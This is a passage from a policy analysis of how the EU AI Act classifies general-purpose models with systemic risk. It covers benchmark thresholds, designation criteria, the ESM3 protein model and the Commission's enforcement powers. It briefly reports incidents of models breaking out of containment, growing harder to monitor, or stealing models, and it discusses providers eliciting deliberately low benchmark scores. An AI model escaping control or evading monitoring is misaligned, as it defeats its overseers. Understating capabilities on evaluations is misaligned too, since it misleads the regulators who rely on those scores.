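| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.52 | 13 | 8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.99 | 9 | 5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.78 | 6 | 4 |
| o1-preview | 2.79 | 2 | 1 |

With o1-preview as the reference model, only OpenAI would have models in the class. With Llama 3.1 405B, eight companies would, including Amazon, Meta and the French company Mistral. The data and formula are the same for all four reference models, so there is no statistical basis for choosing among them.

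The Act's definition does not settle the choice either, since it refers to "the most advanced" models without saying how many there are. GPT-4o ranked only ninth in the table, so counting it among the most advanced is a generous reading of that phrase. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest setting the threshold between the weakest model in the most advanced group and the strongest model outside it, but the regulator would still have to decide which models belong in the group.

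The regulator could make the decision less arbitrary by fixing a rule in advance, such as a cutoff at the fifth-best score or a set distance below the top score. Providers could then predict the result, and the regulator would find it harder to favour a particular company. But under a rule based on rank, a developer that released several versions of one model could fill the top places and push its competitors out of the class.

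### What a general score says about danger

Hobbhahn and colleagues aimed to measure general capabilities and leave open whether the method is suitable for deciding which models have systemic risk. The capability score is a plausible measure of generality and capability, but recital 111 also calls for benchmarks that predict systemic risk.

A high score on general benchmarks may indicate high-impact capabilities. Someone could use a model's skill at scientific reasoning and programming to design a weapon or attack a computer network. If models that do well on one kind of task usually do well on others, a high general score is a warning sign even for abilities no one has tested.

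The evidence for this is limited. The study cites research showing that models rank similarly across benchmarks, but those models were image classifiers. The four benchmarks in the example do not test how well a model manipulates people, finds weaknesses in software or plans laboratory work. Hobbhahn and colleagues themselves say that coding benchmarks would not help assess biological capabilities.

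A single score also hides differences between models with similar totals. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* notes that most people score almost perfectly on some tests of abstract reasoning but close to chance on questions like those in GPQA, while many AI models show the opposite pattern. No single index can produce both rankings, so the post measures skills on four separate scales. Differences between AI models are usually smaller, but the same problem arises when one model is much better at science and another at programming.

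Even a single benchmark can be hard to interpret. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* points out that many benchmarks do not measure exactly what their developers intended, for example because the tasks also require unrelated skills. A low score may then come from a weakness in those skills rather than in the ability being tested.

For these reasons, the score is better for choosing which models to examine than for ruling out systemic risk. A high score fits the legal definition fairly well because Article 3(64) refers to capabilities in general, but a model with a low score may still have a dangerous specialised ability. Vanschoren's proposed safety benchmarks are meant to detect such abilities.

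### Saturated benchmarks

The study's scores are now mainly of historical interest, because its 33 models date from early 2025 or before and the leading models of late 2026 are far more capable. In the study, o3-mini already scored 97.0% on HumanEval and 95.2% on MATH level 5, which left later models little room to improve. Leading models have since come close to the maximum on MMLU-Pro and GPQA-diamond too, so none of the four benchmarks now separates the best models well.

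Saturation caps the capability score at 4.90, which a model would get by answering every question correctly. Two models that got 96% and 98% on all four benchmarks would differ by only 0.20, although one might be much better at tasks the benchmarks do not cover. For comparison, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 differ by 0.83.

The rule for identifying saturation is so strict that it would have kept HumanEval in the basket, even though Hobbhahn and colleagues thought the benchmark was plausibly saturated. The three most capable models in the table scored 97.0%, 95.1% and 93.9% on HumanEval, and none was within one percentage point of 100%.

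Faulty questions make this worse. If 5% of the answers in the answer key are wrong, a model that always answers correctly will score about 95%. The best models' scores could then level off there without ever meeting the definition of saturation. Hobbhahn and colleagues would let the regulator lower the ceiling in such cases, but the regulator would first need to find the faulty questions. It might be more practical to check whether the best models' scores still differ by more than the measurement error.

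A saturated benchmark can still exclude weak models. MMLU-Pro could remain the first step of the screen even if it no longer separates the leading models, but the 65% limit would have to rise as ordinary models improved. The final step needs harder tasks. Hobbhahn and colleagues already wanted the basket to include at least one agent benchmark and probably several, and the case for this is stronger now that question sets barely distinguish the best models.

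### Updating the test every six months

Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend reviewing the benchmarks, the capability threshold and the test instructions every six months. The legal definition requires something like this, because the most advanced models keep changing.

Each update could also change the scores of existing models. The formula uses averages and standard deviations across the models in the regulator's data, so adding stronger models raises the averages and lowers the other models' scores. The regulator would have to publish a complete formula and threshold for each edition, and providers could compare scores only within an edition.

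If newer models raised the capability cutoff at an update, a model below the compute threshold could drop out of the systemic-risk class, but a model above the threshold would still be subject to the presumption.

Delegated acts are poorly suited to a six-month cycle. After the Commission adopts one, Article 97 gives the European Parliament and the Council three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. The objection period alone could therefore last as long as an edition of the test, and the Commission must first consult experts and draft the text.

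Updating even a single number, the compute threshold, takes a long time. In July 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission would brief member states on its plans that September. In April 2026, the Commission still had not committed to an update, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). A basket of benchmarks would give governments and companies much more to argue about, since every choice of benchmark favours some models over others.

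The Commission could try using a delegated act to set out the method, the rules for choosing benchmarks and the rule for setting the threshold, while the AI Office published the current set of benchmarks and the formula twice a year. This would give providers stable rules while keeping the benchmarks and formula up to date. But the benchmarks and formula would determine which companies have extra duties, and a company just above the threshold could argue in court that such a decision belonged in the delegated act itself.

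The Commission could also publish a capability test as non-binding guidance, which it could update at any time. Providers could use the test to support a rebuttal, and the AI Office could use it to find models below the compute threshold that deserve a closer look. The Commission would still normally have to designate such a model before the systemic-risk duties applied to it.

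## How the Commission can designate a model below the threshold

A designation is a Commission decision that a particular model has systemic risk. Under Article 52(4) of the AI Act, the Commission can designate a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent to high-impact capabilities, regardless of its training compute. Under Article 52(1), it can also designate a model whose provider failed to notify it as required.

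### Equivalence and failure to notify

The provider's duties start at different times in the two cases, as the European Commission explains in its Guidelines.

| | Equivalence, Article 52(4) | Failure to notify, Article 52(1) |
|---|---|---|
| What the Commission has to find | Capabilities or an impact equivalent to high-impact capabilities, based on Annex XIII | The model met the condition for high-impact capabilities, and the provider did not notify the Commission |
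| When the duties start | When the Commission informs the provider of its decision | When the model met the condition |
| Fine for not notifying | None, because the provider had no duty to notify | Possible under Article 101 |
| Right to request a reassessment | After six months | None in Article 52 |

Suppose two models come out on 1 May and the Commission designates both on 1 November. The first took 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and the Commission designates it for equivalence, so its provider's duties start on 1 November. The second took 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which its provider never reported. That provider's duties started when the model crossed the compute threshold, some time before 1 May. If the provider did nothing to meet them, it has been in breach for more than six months by 1 November, and the Commission can fine it for both the breach and the failure to report.

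Article 101 allows fines only for intentional or negligent breaches, so a provider whose careful compute estimate turned out slightly too low would have a defence.

Failure to notify is mostly a problem above the threshold, but Article 52(1) covers any general-purpose model "presenting systemic risks of which it has not been notified". Read literally, this would let the Commission designate a small model with frontier capabilities and backdate its provider's duties. That would be hard to reconcile with the Commission's advice that it does not expect such a provider to notify it. Equivalence is the safer ground for designating a model below the threshold.

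### The criteria in Annex XIII

The Commission must consider seven criteria when assessing whether a model is equivalent. The left-hand column below summarises them from Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, which reproduces the Annex. The Annex does not specify what evidence would show each criterion or where the Commission would get it, so the other two columns are an interpretation.

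| Criterion | Evidence | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Number of parameters | The model's configuration files | The provider, or anyone who downloads the weights of an open model |
| (b) Quality or size of the dataset | Token counts and records of how the developer filtered the data | The provider; the public summary of training content gives only a rough idea |
| (c) Training compute, or estimates of cost, time or energy | Chip logs, cloud bills and electricity records | The provider, its cloud company or the data centre's owner |
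| (d) Types of input and output, and the state-of-the-art thresholds for each type | Product documentation, and the best results for each type of model | Mostly public, but someone would have to set the thresholds |
| (e) Benchmarks and evaluations, including autonomy, adaptability, scalability and access to tools | Test results and records of what the model can connect to | The provider, outside evaluators and the AI Office |
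| (f) High impact on the internal market because of reach | The number of business accounts in the EU | The provider and the cloud companies that resell the model |
| (g) Number of registered end users | User accounts | The provider for its own apps, and other companies for theirs |

Even ordinary providers must keep technical documentation, which covers much of (a) to (d). Evidence for (e) is harder to get, because the provider of a model below the threshold has no duty to run the tests that Article 55 requires. The Commission may have to test the model itself or rely on results that outsiders publish.

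Some of the criteria are ambiguous. A mixture-of-experts model has many more parameters than it uses for any one token, and the Annex does not specify which number counts. Compute is also a criterion, under (c), and can count for or against designation. A model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP is close to the threshold, which supports designating it, while one trained with 10^24 FLOP would need stronger evidence from the other criteria.

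The Annex gives the criteria no weights and sets no minimum number of them that a model must meet. Recital 111 calls for an "overall assessment". DeepSeek-V3, for example, used only about a third of the compute threshold but scored well above GPT-4o on the capability score in the JRC study. Its compute (criterion (c)) would count against designation and its capabilities (criterion (e)) in favour, and the Commission would have to explain why one mattered more. This freedom lets the Commission deal with unusual models, but a provider can't work out in advance whether its model is at risk of designation.

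Capability and impact are alternative grounds for designation. Criteria (a) to (e) mostly concern what a model can do, and (f) and (g) concern how many businesses and people have access to it. The Commission has to consider all seven, but it could base a decision on either group. It did something similar with iPadOS, which it designated under the Digital Markets Act (DMA) even though its user count was slightly below the threshold.

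The Act is less clear about what the capabilities or impact have to be equivalent to. The Annex refers back to Article 51(1)(a), which mentions high-impact capabilities but not impact, so to compare impact, the Commission would first have to decide how much impact such capabilities usually have. Recital 111 instead compares the model with those "captured by the set threshold". This standard is easier to meet, because the compute threshold also captures models well behind the frontier. Since a recital cannot override an article, a cautious Commission would compare a model with the most advanced ones.

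### How a qualified alert works

The Commission can designate a model on the basis of equivalence, either on its own initiative or after a qualified alert, which is a formal warning from the scientific panel to the AI Office. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the panel can send an alert if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions in Article 51. The alert must include the provider's contact details, the relevant facts and the panel's reasons.

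The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) contains the detailed procedure:

1. Members of the panel can start preparing an alert at any time.
2. If they need information from the provider, the member acting as rapporteur can ask the AI Office to have the Commission request it. At least a third of the panel must agree, and the Office can refuse if it considers the request unnecessary or disproportionate.
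3. A majority of all the members must support the alert. With 60 members, this means 31 votes.
4. The AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to request information, evaluate the model or take other measures. If it decides against all of these, it closes the alert.
5. Before it takes any measures, the Office informs the AI Board, which represents the member states.

The two-week period starts only when the alert is complete, and the Office can ask for more information before then. The deadline applies only to the decision on whether to investigate, and neither the Regulation nor Article 52 sets one for the designation itself. The Office must give the panel reasons if it refuses a request for information, but the Regulation does not require it to give reasons for closing an alert.

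The panel's independence has practical limits. The AI Office and the JRC jointly run its secretariat, which appoints the rapporteur, so members who want information from a provider depend on the Commission's staff at two points. The Commission also pays experts only for tasks that the AI Office has requested, so members who draft an alert on their own initiative are not paid for it.

Article 52(4) refers only to alerts about a concrete risk at EU level. It omits alerts that a model meets the conditions in Article 51, which is odd because those are more obviously about classification. The omission probably makes little difference, because the Commission could respond to either kind of alert by designating the model on its own initiative.

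### What the panel has done so far

Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* that the Commission would rely on the scientific panel's alerts to monitor models between August 2025, when providers' duties began, and August 2026, when the Commission gained its full powers. But it appointed the panel's 60 members only on 1 June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026), so the panel could not send alerts for the first ten months of that period.

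Some panel members have worked on questions that a designation would raise. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists Marius Hobbhahn, who co-wrote the JRC study on measuring high-impact capabilities, and Cassidy Nelson, who works on biological risks from AI. The Commission called a special meeting of the panel on 9 October 2026 to discuss incidents in which developers had lost control of models, and whether models were becoming harder to monitor.

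After that meeting, the panel contributed questions to the information requests the AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The Office asked the companies about every case in which a model had broken out of containment, whether the EU was affected and what they had changed as a result. The panel's members met in person for the first time on 23 November and discussed the scope of their initial work on evaluations and several kinds of risk.

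The Commission mentions no qualified alert in its accounts of this work, and there appears to be no public record of one as of early December 2026. The panel could have sent one confidentially, since the Regulation does not specifically require anyone to publish alerts. So far, the panel's known role has been to advise the AI Office on investigations of frontier companies, not to look for overlooked models below the threshold.

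### Reach and the 10,000 business users

Under criterion (f), a model is presumed to have a high impact on the internal market because of its reach if its provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU. The Digital Markets Act uses the same number, but only alongside its other thresholds.

The presumption based on business users settles only one of the seven criteria, whereas the compute presumption classifies the model. The model stays outside the systemic-risk class until the Commission makes a decision, so reaching 10,000 business customers does not oblige a provider to notify anyone. The Annex gives no figure for end users in criterion (g), so even a very large number of them does not create a presumption.

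"Made available to" could also cover businesses that never use the model. If a cloud company offers a model to all its customers, and 10,000 European businesses have accounts, the provider has arguably made the model available to every one of them. An open model, by contrast, could be in use all over Europe with hardly any registered users, because businesses can download the weights and run them on their own computers without registering.

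*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Fernandez Llorca, Noroozian and Gomez, 2025), a study in the JRC's collection, proposes a more direct way to measure reach. It defines reach as the number of people who directly interact with a model, whether through a user interface such as a chatbot or through an API, which lets other software send requests to the model.

Counting people and counting businesses can give very different results. Suppose one provider has 12,000 small firms as customers, each with five employees who use its model. The presumption applies, although only 60,000 people use the model. Another provider has 300 business customers, so the presumption doesn't apply, even though one of them is a bank that has built the model into an app with 20 million users.

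The proposed "reach trigger" would set thresholds above which providers must report, specify the figures they must submit, and provide a method for calibrating the level at which reach counts towards classification. Fernandez Llorca and colleagues intend the reporting thresholds to keep the burden on providers small. The trigger would complement evidence on compute, capabilities and safety.

A count of users would be most reliable for a provider's own apps, where users have accounts. Through an API, the provider sees requests but not the people who make them. A bank that builds an app on the model knows how many customers use it, but the provider might not. Adding up the users of several apps would also count some people more than once. The Commission could ask the largest downstream companies for their figures, or accept estimates based on the number of requests. For open models, it might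 have to rely on download counts and surveys, neither of which shows how many people use a model.

### Whether wide use is enough without frontier capabilities

The Act's text gives good grounds for arguing that the Commission can designate a widely used model that is well behind the frontier. Article 51(1)(b) refers to equivalent capabilities "or an impact", and the words "or an impact" would add little if a model also needed equivalent capabilities. Recital 111 likewise treats significant impact due to a model's reach as an alternative to high-impact capabilities.

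It also makes sense as policy, because some harms depend more on the number of users than on how advanced the model is. Fernandez Llorca and colleagues give bias as an example. A slight bias affects few decisions when few people use the model, but if thousands of employers use it to sort job applications, the same applicants may lose out everywhere. Hacker and colleagues describe how such errors could spread through hiring, lending and content moderation at once. They also point to image models that were not at the frontier but caused serious harm when people used them to make fake nude pictures.

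The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on illegal and harmful content online, already gives extra duties to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, however advanced their technology is. Hacker and colleagues think it identifies systemic risk better than the AI Act does. A platform with old technology keeps its duties as long as it has enough users, whereas an AI model can stop being among the most advanced.

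The main legal objection rests on Article 3(65), which defines a systemic risk as one specific to high-impact capabilities. Article 52(4) allows the Commission to designate a model as "presenting systemic risks", so a provider could argue that the definition applies to every designation. Hacker and colleagues reluctantly accept a reading in which a systemic risk has to be significantly greater in the most advanced models than in others. Bias in an ordinary model would not qualify under that reading, however many people it affected.

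The definition also requires a significant impact on the EU market. A provider could argue that discrimination harms people's rights but has little effect on the market. Hacker and colleagues prefer a broader reading, in which the market includes the legal protections that govern it. The definition partly supports this reading, since it lists harm to fundamental rights as a possible source of market impact.

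Designation might not help much with these harms either. A model can discriminate in one product and be harmless in another, so the company that builds the product may be better placed to find the problem. Most providers are likely to meet their duties through the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code from July 2025. Its list of specified risks covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Hacker and colleagues criticise the list for leaving out discrimination. The code still requires providers to consider other risks, but they will probably focus on the listed ones.

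Many widely used models are part of a platform or search engine that the Digital Services Act covers. Under recital 118 of the AI Act, the platform's risk management normally counts as fulfilling the corresponding AI duties, unless the model poses significant systemic risks that the Digital Services Act does not cover.

The Commission can probably designate a model mainly on the basis of its reach, since reading the Act otherwise would leave the word "impact" with almost no purpose. But a decision based on user numbers alone would be vulnerable in court. It would be stronger if the Commission could also show that the model was fairly capable and that a particular harm grew with both its capabilities and its number of users.

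### The protein model ESM3

ESM3 raises the opposite problem, because it has advanced capabilities in one field and relatively few users. It is a family of models that predict and design proteins. A user enters part of the information about a protein, such as a section of its amino acid sequence, its three-dimensional shape or keywords for its function, and the model fills in the rest. The three versions have 1.4 billion, 7 billion and 98 billion parameters. Anyone can download the smallest, but the other two are available only through the developer's API, which has safety filters.

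Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* that the Commission should designate ESM3. They divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier: designing the agent, building it, learning from tests and turning it into a weapon. They focus on the smallest version because a malicious user could easily copy it and run it without supervision.

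This is weak evidence of danger. Qureshi and colleagues describe their ratings as subjective and did not test them in experiments. Their seven steps also barely cover practical obstacles such as getting materials and laboratory access. Peppin and colleagues, whom they cite, think current biological tools are unlikely to add much to real-world risk. The Commission would need better evidence, though an alert from the panel could be a way to start collecting it.

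Criterion (d) is the part of the Annex that best supports designating ESM3, because it gives biological sequences as an example of a specific type of input or output. It also refers to state-of-the-art thresholds for each type of model, which suggests comparing ESM3 with other protein models rather than chatbots. Qureshi and colleagues add that ESM3 is among the leading models for protein design, which is relevant to criterion (e).

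However, the Commission can designate only a general-purpose AI model, so Annex XIII matters only if ESM3 has "significant generality" and can perform a wide range of distinct tasks. ESM3 can invent new protein sequences, predict a protein's structure and function, and find a sequence that would produce a given structure, but these different tasks all concern proteins.

Recital 98 offers some support, because it treats models as general if they have at least a billion parameters and were trained on a large amount of data using self-supervision, which means learning to fill in missing parts of the data. Recital 99, however, gives models that generate text, audio, images or video as typical examples of general models.

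The Commission's Guidelines make designation harder. Their indicative test for a general-purpose model is that it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission chose these abilities because it thinks models that generate language can usually do the widest range of tasks. ESM3 generates proteins, not human language. The Guidelines also give examples of models that are out of scope despite using 10^24 FLOP, such as those trained specifically to play chess or to simulate weather and physical systems.

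Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the Guidelines offer no clear route to classifying ESM3, but they give little attention to an exception for models that fail the indicative test. Such a model is still a general-purpose model if it displays significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The Commission could use this exception for ESM3 without changing the Guidelines, but it would have to explain why several protein tasks count as a wide range when several weather tasks presumably do not.

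Qureshi and colleagues take the mention of biological sequences as a sign that the legislators had biological risks in mind, and they are probably right. But the mention does not settle whether the Act covers specialised protein models. A general-purpose model can accept both text and biological sequences, so the example has a purpose even if specialised models are outside the Act.

### A problem with ESM3's compute figure

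Qureshi and colleagues write that the smallest version of ESM3 took 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP to train, about ten times the Guidelines' figure for general-purpose models. They cite a 2024 paper by ESM3's developers, Hayes and colleagues, but the paper appears to give this amount of compute for the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters.

The Guidelines' formula (6 × parameters × training tokens) supports this. Qureshi and colleagues give the size of the dataset as 771 billion tokens, so a developer who trained on each token once would use:

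- smallest version: 6 × 1.4 billion × 771 billion ≈ 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP
- largest version: 6 × 98 billion × 771 billion ≈ 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP

Developers can train on the same data more than once. To reach 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, the largest version would need to go through the dataset about 2.4 times, which is plausible. The smallest would need to go through it about 165 times.

If the figure belongs to the largest version, the smallest version probably fails both parts of the indicative test. It would need more than 15 passes through the dataset to reach 10^23 FLOP. It has more than a billion parameters, as recital 98 requires, but the Commission says in its Guidelines that developers typically use about 10^23 FLOP to train a model of that size on a large amount of data. A provider could argue that a model trained with much less compute does not fit the recital.

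The error weakens the case for designating the version that worries Qureshi and colleagues most. The largest version easily passes the compute part of the test and fails only the language part, but it is also the one with safety filters and controlled access. Even that version used only about 11% of the compute threshold for presuming systemic risk.

The paper proposes three remedies. The first is to remove the language requirement from the Guidelines, which would bring in the largest version of the model but probably not the smallest. The second is to test for generality within a specialised field, which could cover both versions if the Commission did not combine the test with the compute figure. The third is to amend the Act so that the Commission could designate any model that meets the Annex XIII criteria, whether or not it is general-purpose. This would remove the problem entirely but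 requires new legislation. The paper also considers other laws, such as export controls on biological AI models.

None of these changes would recall the copies of ESM3 that people have already downloaded. Qureshi and colleagues describe restricting access as a typical safety measure for such models, but it would work only for the larger versions and future ones.

### Asking the Commission to reassess a designation

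A provider whose model the Commission has designated for equivalence can ask for a reassessment six months after the decision. Under Article 52(5), the request must contain "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since then. If the Commission reassesses the model and keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

If the Commission designated a model on 1 March, the provider could request reassessment from 1 September. If the Commission then confirmed the designation on 1 December, the provider could request reassessment again from 1 June. Article 52 does not set a deadline for the Commission's answer or suspend the provider's duties in the meantime.

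In a designation for equivalence, no presumption of systemic risk applies, so the Commission has to make the case and give its reasons. After designation, a provider that requests a reassessment has to show that something has changed. The Commission must take the request into account, but it "may" decide to reassess, so it can also decline. A provider that submits a rebuttal has to show from the start that its model is an exception, but it is entitled to have the Commission accept or reject its arguments.

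Because a request for reassessment must give new reasons, a provider cannot use it to correct a mistake in the original decision. If the Commission misread a benchmark result, the provider should object before the decision, when it has the right to be heard, or challenge the decision in the EU courts. The deadline for going to court is about two months, which will have passed long before the provider can request a reassessment.

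A designation based on capability should become easier to contest over time. If the Commission designates a model because it matches the best ones, and much better models come out over the next year, the provider has a new reason to contest the designation and can document it with public benchmark scores. If the model was designated for its reach, the provider could show that its number of users had fallen.

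This gives models trained with less compute an advantage. A model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP can leave the systemic-risk class once newer models overtake it, but an equally capable model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP cannot leave this way.

### The missing public list

Since August 2025, Article 52(6) has required the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but the Commission appears not to have published one as of early December 2026. There also appears to be no public record of the Commission designating a model on either ground.

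The AI Office must already have some idea of which models belong on the list, since it sent their providers the additional questions that Mätzler describes. Protecting trade secrets might justify leaving out details such as a model's exact training compute or the name of an unreleased model, but it is hard to see how it could justify having no list.

The list would be useful partly because the system depends on providers' reports about themselves. Uuk summarises a November 2026 open letter to EU leaders in which The Future Society and other organisations made this point and called on the EU to verify providers' claims about compute and test results. If the Commission published the list, researchers and competitors could see which models were missing and tell the AI Office or members of the scientific panel. Without the list, outsiders cannot tell whether the Commission examined a model below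 the threshold and decided not to designate it, or never examined it.

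## How the Commission can check the evidence, and how far scores can be trusted

A provider that contests the presumption has the model, the training records and nearly all the test results, while the Commission starts with only what the provider sends. Until August 2026, the Commission had no power to demand more. In May, iTnews' *EU says OpenAI offers to open access to cyber security model* reported that OpenAI had offered the Commission access to a model, but talks with Anthropic were not far enough along for a spokesman to say whether it would do the same. Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety* reported that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice president for technology, expected access to become mandatory "where necessary" from August.

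### Information requests, evaluations and fines

The mildest of the Commission's new powers is to request information. Under *Article 91*, it can ask a provider for the documentation the provider has to keep, and for anything else it needs to assess the provider's compliance with the Act. Each request must state its purpose and legal basis, set a deadline and mention the fines for false answers.

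If the answers are not enough to assess compliance, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself, after consulting the AI Board. *Article 92* lets the Commission appoint independent experts for this and request access to the model through an API or other means, including source code. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks at EU level, but only if the model is already in the systemic-risk class.

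The Commission can enforce both powers with fines. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 101*, a provider that ignores a request, gives misleading answers or refuses access can be fined up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, the same maximum as for any other breach. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a lower maximum of 1% or €7.5 million for these failures, but Article 101 contains no such maximum.

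The fine for false information may not cover the rebuttal itself. Article 101 mentions incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in the same clause as failures to answer an Article 91 request. A provider could argue that the clause applies only to replies to such requests, not to benchmark results it submitted on its own initiative. The Commission can avoid this problem by formally requesting the same results under Article 91.

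### Which powers help decide a classification

Neither Article 91 nor Article 92 names classification as a purpose. How useful they are depends on the model's position, and their wording suggests the following:

| Situation | Information request | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Above the compute threshold, with a rebuttal pending | Yes | Yes, because the model counts as one with systemic risk in the meantime |
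| Above the threshold, with the rebuttal accepted | Yes, to check the provider's remaining duties | Only if information requests leave a question of compliance open |
| Apparently below the threshold, but the provider may have underreported its compute | Yes, to check whether it should have notified the Commission | Yes, if its answers are insufficient |
| Below the threshold, but possibly equivalent to the best models | Existing documentation, and information that the scientific panel needs | No clear ground before designation |

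The Office's power to investigate systemic risks ends when the Commission accepts a rebuttal, because the model is then no longer classified as having systemic risk. The Commission therefore has good reason to test the finished model, if one exists, before accepting the provider's arguments.

The powers are weakest when the Commission is considering whether to designate a model for equivalence. The provider may have complied with every rule, which leaves no breach to investigate. The Commission can still request the technical documentation that Article 53 requires, including test results, unless the model qualifies for the open-source exemption. The scientific panel can also ask the Commission to obtain information for its own tasks, which include advising on classification. (Article 91 cites the paragraph on the experts' qualifications instead of the one that lists their tasks, apparently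 by mistake.)

Article 92 offers no similar alternative. The Office can investigate a model's systemic risks only after the Commission has classified the model, even though an evaluation might be the best way to decide whether to classify it. A qualified alert does not solve this, because Article 92 mentions alerts only as a reason to investigate models that already have systemic risk.

The Commission can often test such a model without using Article 92. It can download an open model's weights or pay for access to a commercial model. But an ordinary customer usually has to use the model with the provider's safety filters on, and can't see how the provider trained it.

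### What the implementing rules add

Article 92 leaves the details of access to further rules, which the Commission adopted on 20 July 2026. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the Commission to request a model's weights, access to the computers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. The Commission can ask for every level of access the provider's own employees have. The provider must not impose technical limits that would materially impede the evaluation, such as a connection too slow to run the tests.

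The Commission can also require a provider to switch off logging of the Commission's tests where necessary to protect the evaluation. Otherwise, the provider could read the test questions sent to its servers and train later versions of the model on them.

Outside experts must be independent of the provider. To judge this, the Commission considers shared ownership, management and staff, as well as contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. This could exclude some of the best candidates, because evaluators often gain experience with frontier models by working for the companies that develop them. The Commission can choose experts through an open call or appoint members of the scientific panel directly, and providers can object to its choice.

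The rest of the Regulation covers proceedings that may lead to a fine. A provider gets at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see unredacted documents in the Commission's file if they agree not to pass them on. The Regulation grants this access only in fining proceedings, so a provider whose rebuttal the Commission is about to reject cannot rely on it. Similar access would help with rebuttals, because the provider's outside experts could then examine competitors' unpublished test results.

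The Commission has five years to impose a fine for false information. Each investigative step restarts the period, up to a total of ten years, not counting time spent in court. A provider that submitted misleading scores in 2026 could therefore still face a fine long after replacing the model.

### The first requests for information

The Commission sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, as Mätzler reports. On 26 August, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) put the number of recipients at more than 30, in the United States, Europe and Asia. The same day, Virkkunen said that the Commission had used its powers for the first time that week, as Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported, so the date of 29 August given in some accounts cannot be right. That date probably comes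 from a LinkedIn post that Virkkunen published over the weekend of 29 and 30 August, which The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) quotes.

The Commission did not name the companies. Virkkunen told Euractiv that they included some developers of the most advanced models, but that the Commission had not written to every provider because it was already in close contact with some of them. The safety questions concerned:

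- how companies protect their models from theft, whether by people or by AI
- how much access they give to outside evaluators
- what they do with safety recommendations from outside the company
- how they monitor the use of a model after release

The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. Benchmark scores and training compute do not appear in these accounts, so the requests seem to have been more about how providers meet their duties than about which models belong in the systemic-risk class.

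In its AI Act Service Desk FAQ, the European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues its "first tool of choice" and says it may use its formal powers if the dialogues are not sufficient. Starting informally saves time for a small office, but a provider that gives a misleading answer in a dialogue may not face the fine that applies to misleading answers to formal requests.

### Evaluators inside the companies

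So far, all publicly known uses of the new powers appear to be information requests. Evaluations require more people than these requests do. Pisonero Hernández reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety before the powers took effect. Christoph considers qualified independent evaluators even scarcer than the Office's own staff.

The Office is trying to find out which outside evaluators it can rely on. At a workshop in July 2026, it presented a draft system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence to experts from 19 organisations. The European Commission's report on the workshop, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, says the reaction was positive, with some concerns. The system is mainly for evaluators that providers use to meet their Article 55 duties, but the Commission could apply similar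 criteria to test results in a rebuttal.

The Office's next workshop, planned for January 2027, is about embedded evaluations, in which independent evaluators get employee-like access to a company's models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. In its *Call for participants*, published on 27 November 2026, the European Commission asks experts how much access these evaluators should have, who should judge their qualifications, what they may publish, and when a company can remove or delay parts of a report.

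*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, by researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI and elsewhere, argues that outside evaluators have mostly tested models through external interfaces, which cannot show how a developer uses and controls its models internally. The paper recommends continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every three months. It focuses on monitoring, security and alignment, but assessors working inside the company could also help check a rebuttal, for example by seeing whether the provider had run a test ten times and submitted only the lowest score.

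Embedded evaluations are unlikely to help with models near the compute threshold, though. The AI Office is considering them for models that already have systemic risk, and evaluators may not want to spend months inside a company whose model is well behind the frontier.

### How test settings change a score

Companies usually want high scores, because customers and investors see them, but a provider that makes the capability argument gains from a low one. It can get a low score without falsifying anything, because the score depends partly on the prompts, tools and settings used to elicit the model's capabilities, and the provider chooses these.

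*s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025), by Muennighoff, Yang, Shi and colleagues, shows how much a little extra training and reasoning time can raise a model's score. The researchers started with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba that solved 26.7% of the problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students. Training it on 1,000 questions with worked-out reasoning raised its score to 50%. They then made the model reason for longer by adding the word "Wait" when it would otherwise have stopped, which raised the score to 56.7%.

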